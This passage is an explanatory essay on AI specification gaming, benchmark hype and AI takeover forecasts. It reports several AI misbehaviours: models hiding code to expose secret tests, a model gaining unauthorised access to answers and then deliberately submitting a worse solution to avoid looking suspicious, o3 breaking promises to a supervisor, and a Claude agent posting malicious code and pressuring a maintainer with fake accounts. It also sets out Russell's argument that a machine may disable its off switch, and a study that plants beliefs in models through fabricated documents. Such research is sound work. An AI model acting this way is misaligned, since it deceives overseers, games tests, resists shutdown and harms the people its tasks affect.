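That would be a mild case of specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of a goal without doing what its designer wanted. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a public list of examples, which Simonite reported on in August 2018. The list had about 60 entries by April 2020, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020).

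In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The program flipped the red block over instead. In a boat-racing game, a program earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same ones and never finished. Having a person give the rewards doesn't always prevent such failures. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the human judge.

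The learning worked in all of these cases, but the goal was flawed. Specification gaming therefore differs from the failures above, which more or better training data might reduce. Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as AI improved, because a stronger program can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

The evidence from 2026 supports them. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. Anthropic documented a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its written reasoning was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", whereas the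 boat program had no representation of a judge.

### Does the model follow its developers or its grader?

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers behaves exactly like one that follows the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, explain how they separated the two:

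1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different parties prefer. In one set, the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. Another set has it the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of a model on the first set and a second copy on the reverse.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks. If the first copy uses them much more, the model is siding with the grader.

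Telling a model what the grader likes would not work as well, because the model might treat the statement as a test. The conflict between two parties is also necessary, because if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might use single quotation marks because it inferred that users wanted them too.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. Their responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

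They then switched from quotation marks to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

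The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, about falsifying reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

The researchers checked the method by training other models to please a particular party and testing whether the method identified that party. It mostly did, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method also gave higher readings for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

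None of these results come from the o3 that OpenAI released, which did have safety training. But they cast doubt on the obvious remedy of testing for dishonesty and training it away. A model that does whatever the grader rewards will do well on an honesty test whenever it detects one, and punishing its lies may only teach it which lies the grader catches. Some warnings of an AI takeover start from this problem.

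## Hype and the dispute over superintelligence

People sometimes dismiss warnings of an AI takeover as hype. They may mean that companies oversell their AI products, that progress will be slow, or that talk of catastrophe distracts from real problems. Many people believe all three claims, but none follows from the others. A company can exaggerate what its product does while the technology behind it improves quickly, and quick improvement would make catastrophe a more serious concern.

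In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) defines AI hype as claims about a system's performance or abilities that lack support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. A claim can therefore be hype when someone makes it and still come true later.

### Baidu and the ImageNet test

Simonite covered a clear case of overselling for MIT Technology Review in 2015. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had reported an error rate of 4.58% on the ImageNet test, just below Google's 4.82%. The company boasted of beating Google and Microsoft, according to the AFP story *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015). The contest's organisers then found that Baidu's team had broken the rules.

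Teams could submit results to the test server at most twice a week. Baidu's team used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, according to the organisers' notice, ImageNet (2015). Over five days in March it submitted more than 40 times.

Extra attempts help because a team can pick the luckiest of many similar programs, or use its test scores to decide which methods to develop. Suppose a team tests 200 programs on 100,000 images, and each has a true error rate of 4.8%. Chance alone would typically move a score by about 0.07 percentage points. If the programs made their mistakes independently, the best of the 200 would have a measured error rate of about 4.6% without being any better than the rest. Baidu probably gained less than this 0.2-point difference from luck, because versions of one program share many mistakes, but it led Google by only 0.24 points.

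The organisers asked Baidu to stay away for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a "mistake". The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence explained in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) that Wu believed he had kept to the rules because the team had five members. Lawrence thought there was reasonable doubt about Wu's guilt. A limit of two submissions a week per person would have allowed the team about 240 over the whole period, so the total of roughly 200 fits Wu's account. The burst in March doesn't, since five people could have made at most 20 submissions in those five days, even if the days fell in two different weeks. Five people also had no obvious need for 30 accounts. Baidu fired Wu, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

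Others besides Baidu exaggerated. Lawrence wrote in The Conversation's *AI ‘cheating’ scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* that Baidu's paper claimed only an engineering advance, a bigger computer that could handle more data. MIT Technology Review publicised the result within two days of it appearing online, before other scientists had examined it, and later called the affair machine learning's "first cheating scandal". In *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015), Lawrence mostly blamed researchers, himself included, for treating the contest as more important than it was.

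Baidu had oversold its lead, but image recognition was improving fast. The best error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to Google's undisputed 4.82% three years later, a drop of more than two-thirds.

### What benchmark scores measure

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, still invite this kind of overselling. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, which means that a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle large ones.

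About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a lead was due to chance.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That overstates the evidence. Just over half of the benchmark papers offered some evidence of validity, and a test whose makers offered none may still be good.

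*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to what Baidu did. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This gives the same statistical advantage that Baidu had, but the organisers allowed it. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

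They also found that training could tailor a model to the test. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is good evidence that some scores exaggerate general ability, but it is little help in judging how fast that ability is growing.

### Simonite on Musk

In July 2017 Simonite argued in WIRED that Elon Musk's warnings about AI were a distraction, under the headline *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*. In 2014 Musk had compared work on AI to "summoning the demon." Simonite wrote that Musk kept raising science-fiction scenarios despite his direct experience of the technology's near-term problems.

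Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, found it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people "when a person died in a car he built that was self-driving". Regulators could act to prevent another such death. Overselling could make the problem worse, because drivers who believe a car can drive itself may stop watching the road. Two years earlier Musk had described self-driving as "almost" a solved problem, according to Thais.

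Calo also doubted that the larger danger was real. The Irish Times (2017) quoted an essay in which he wrote that nothing in the research literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even "a lower mammal". He thought this was why predictions of an AI apocalypse came almost entirely from people without formal training in the field, such as Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

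The car crash is a strong argument for regulating cars, but it does little to show that people shouldn't worry about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field), since a society can work on both problems. To show that this worry is a distraction, Calo and Simonite would have needed evidence that attention to superintelligence reduced attention to nearer dangers.

### The reply from those who worried

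Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave perhaps the strongest reply of the time in a 2017 TED talk. Calo's point about training did not apply to him. Russell's argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious or hostile. Suppose a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Nobody programmed it to value survival, but surviving helps it achieve almost any goal. The more capable the machine, the harder it would be to stop, and the more it would matter if its designers had specified the goal badly.

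This argument is compatible with the limits of AI in 2017 and doesn't depend on superintelligence being near. If nobody knows how long the technology will take, and making it safe could take decades too, it makes sense to start early. The near-term problems are partly the same, since a program that flips a Lego block to earn a reward has also satisfied a badly specified goal.

The reply's weakness was a lack of experiments, which had already come up in the discussion of an online post, *Baidu cheats in an AI contest*. The post complained that researchers chased gains of tenths of a percentage point and would ignore safety work because it could only slow them down. A commenter answered that safety researchers had no standard tests and so could not show that their methods were improving. The commenter proposed training AI programs to play online games, and predicted that they would learn to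 harass other players without technically breaking whatever rules the designers set.

Critics have repeated the charge of distraction since the Musk article. In its essay on AI hype, the Reuters Institute cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that journalism about extinction diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. The later counts of news coverage give this little support, because articles on AI's harms mentioned discrimination more often than extinction. But the counts can't show how much more journalists would have written about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

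### Has progress been slow?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals were paid to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

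A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with slow progress. But the agent's work fell short of the professional's on nearly 60% of projects, so a company that marketed it as a replacement for freelancers would be overselling it.

AI has improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. On Tier 4, its hardest part, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too high on it to be told apart.

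The same model scored only 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Its FrontierMath score reflects real mathematical ability but is a very poor measure of professional work in general.

The prediction of slow progress holds up better for the economy. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. Those gains come from spending and wealth. He believes that AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

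Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI's effect on productivity growth appeared small, and they thought the recent pickup probably had older causes. They did most of their analysis by June, so it doesn't cover models released in the autumn.

Furman expects larger productivity gains later. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026) reports that he thinks annual growth in output per hour could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, though not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. After 20 years, the extra percentage point would leave output per hour about 22% higher than without it. Furman estimates that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well. Most have barely started, and some have become less productive while they experiment.

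This lag explains how AI can improve quickly while productivity hardly changes. It is only modest reassurance about catastrophe, because productivity depends on how millions of ordinary firms use AI, whereas a takeover could start with a few of the most capable systems.

### Forecasts and takeover warnings

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for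 experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier.

The panel did less well at forecasting the near future. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, although one fast result doesn't refute a forecast for 2050.

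Individual forecasts have also moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

Paul Christiano expects trouble much sooner. He helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, by a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance at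 about even if development continues as fast as possible.

A week later he put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slows down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said he was speaking as a private citizen. A steady 10% a year would amount to only about 27% over three years, and even odds over that period would require about 21% a year. The estimates are compatible because he also said that next year's risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

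Some of the gap between Christiano and the panel arises because they were answering different questions. AI could become dangerous before it was cheap, on sale and better than professionals in every office job. But most of the disagreement is probably real, since he thinks superintelligence within a year is more likely than the median expert thought AGI was by 2039. He has newer evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. However, AI is strongest in mathematics, and the Remote Labor Index is a reason to be cautious about generalising from it.

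Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the backpropagation and ImageNet papers, told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. He compared human oversight of it to a five-year-old supervising an adult. The analogy illustrates the difficulty, but it assumes that the AI would have different goals from its supervisors. Experimental results, such as the reward-seeking that researchers measured in o3, are better evidence for that assumption.

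Christiano gave another example, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project, then used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off some safeguards for the test and said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The episode shows an AI system deceiving a real person who stood in the way of its task, though it doesn't show that a takeover is likely. In 2017, Russell could illustrate such behavior only with an imaginary coffee machine.

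Calo's argument from credentials no longer works, because Hinton and Christiano helped invent the methods they are warning about. Their expertise doesn't make their probability estimates accurate, and the panel's experts have credentials too, but calling the subject science fiction is much harder than it was in 2017.

It is also harder to separate from nearer problems. Christiano's most urgent request concerns ordinary computer security. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. He admits few people agree with him about the pause, but people who care only about present-day harms would also want to keep intruders out.
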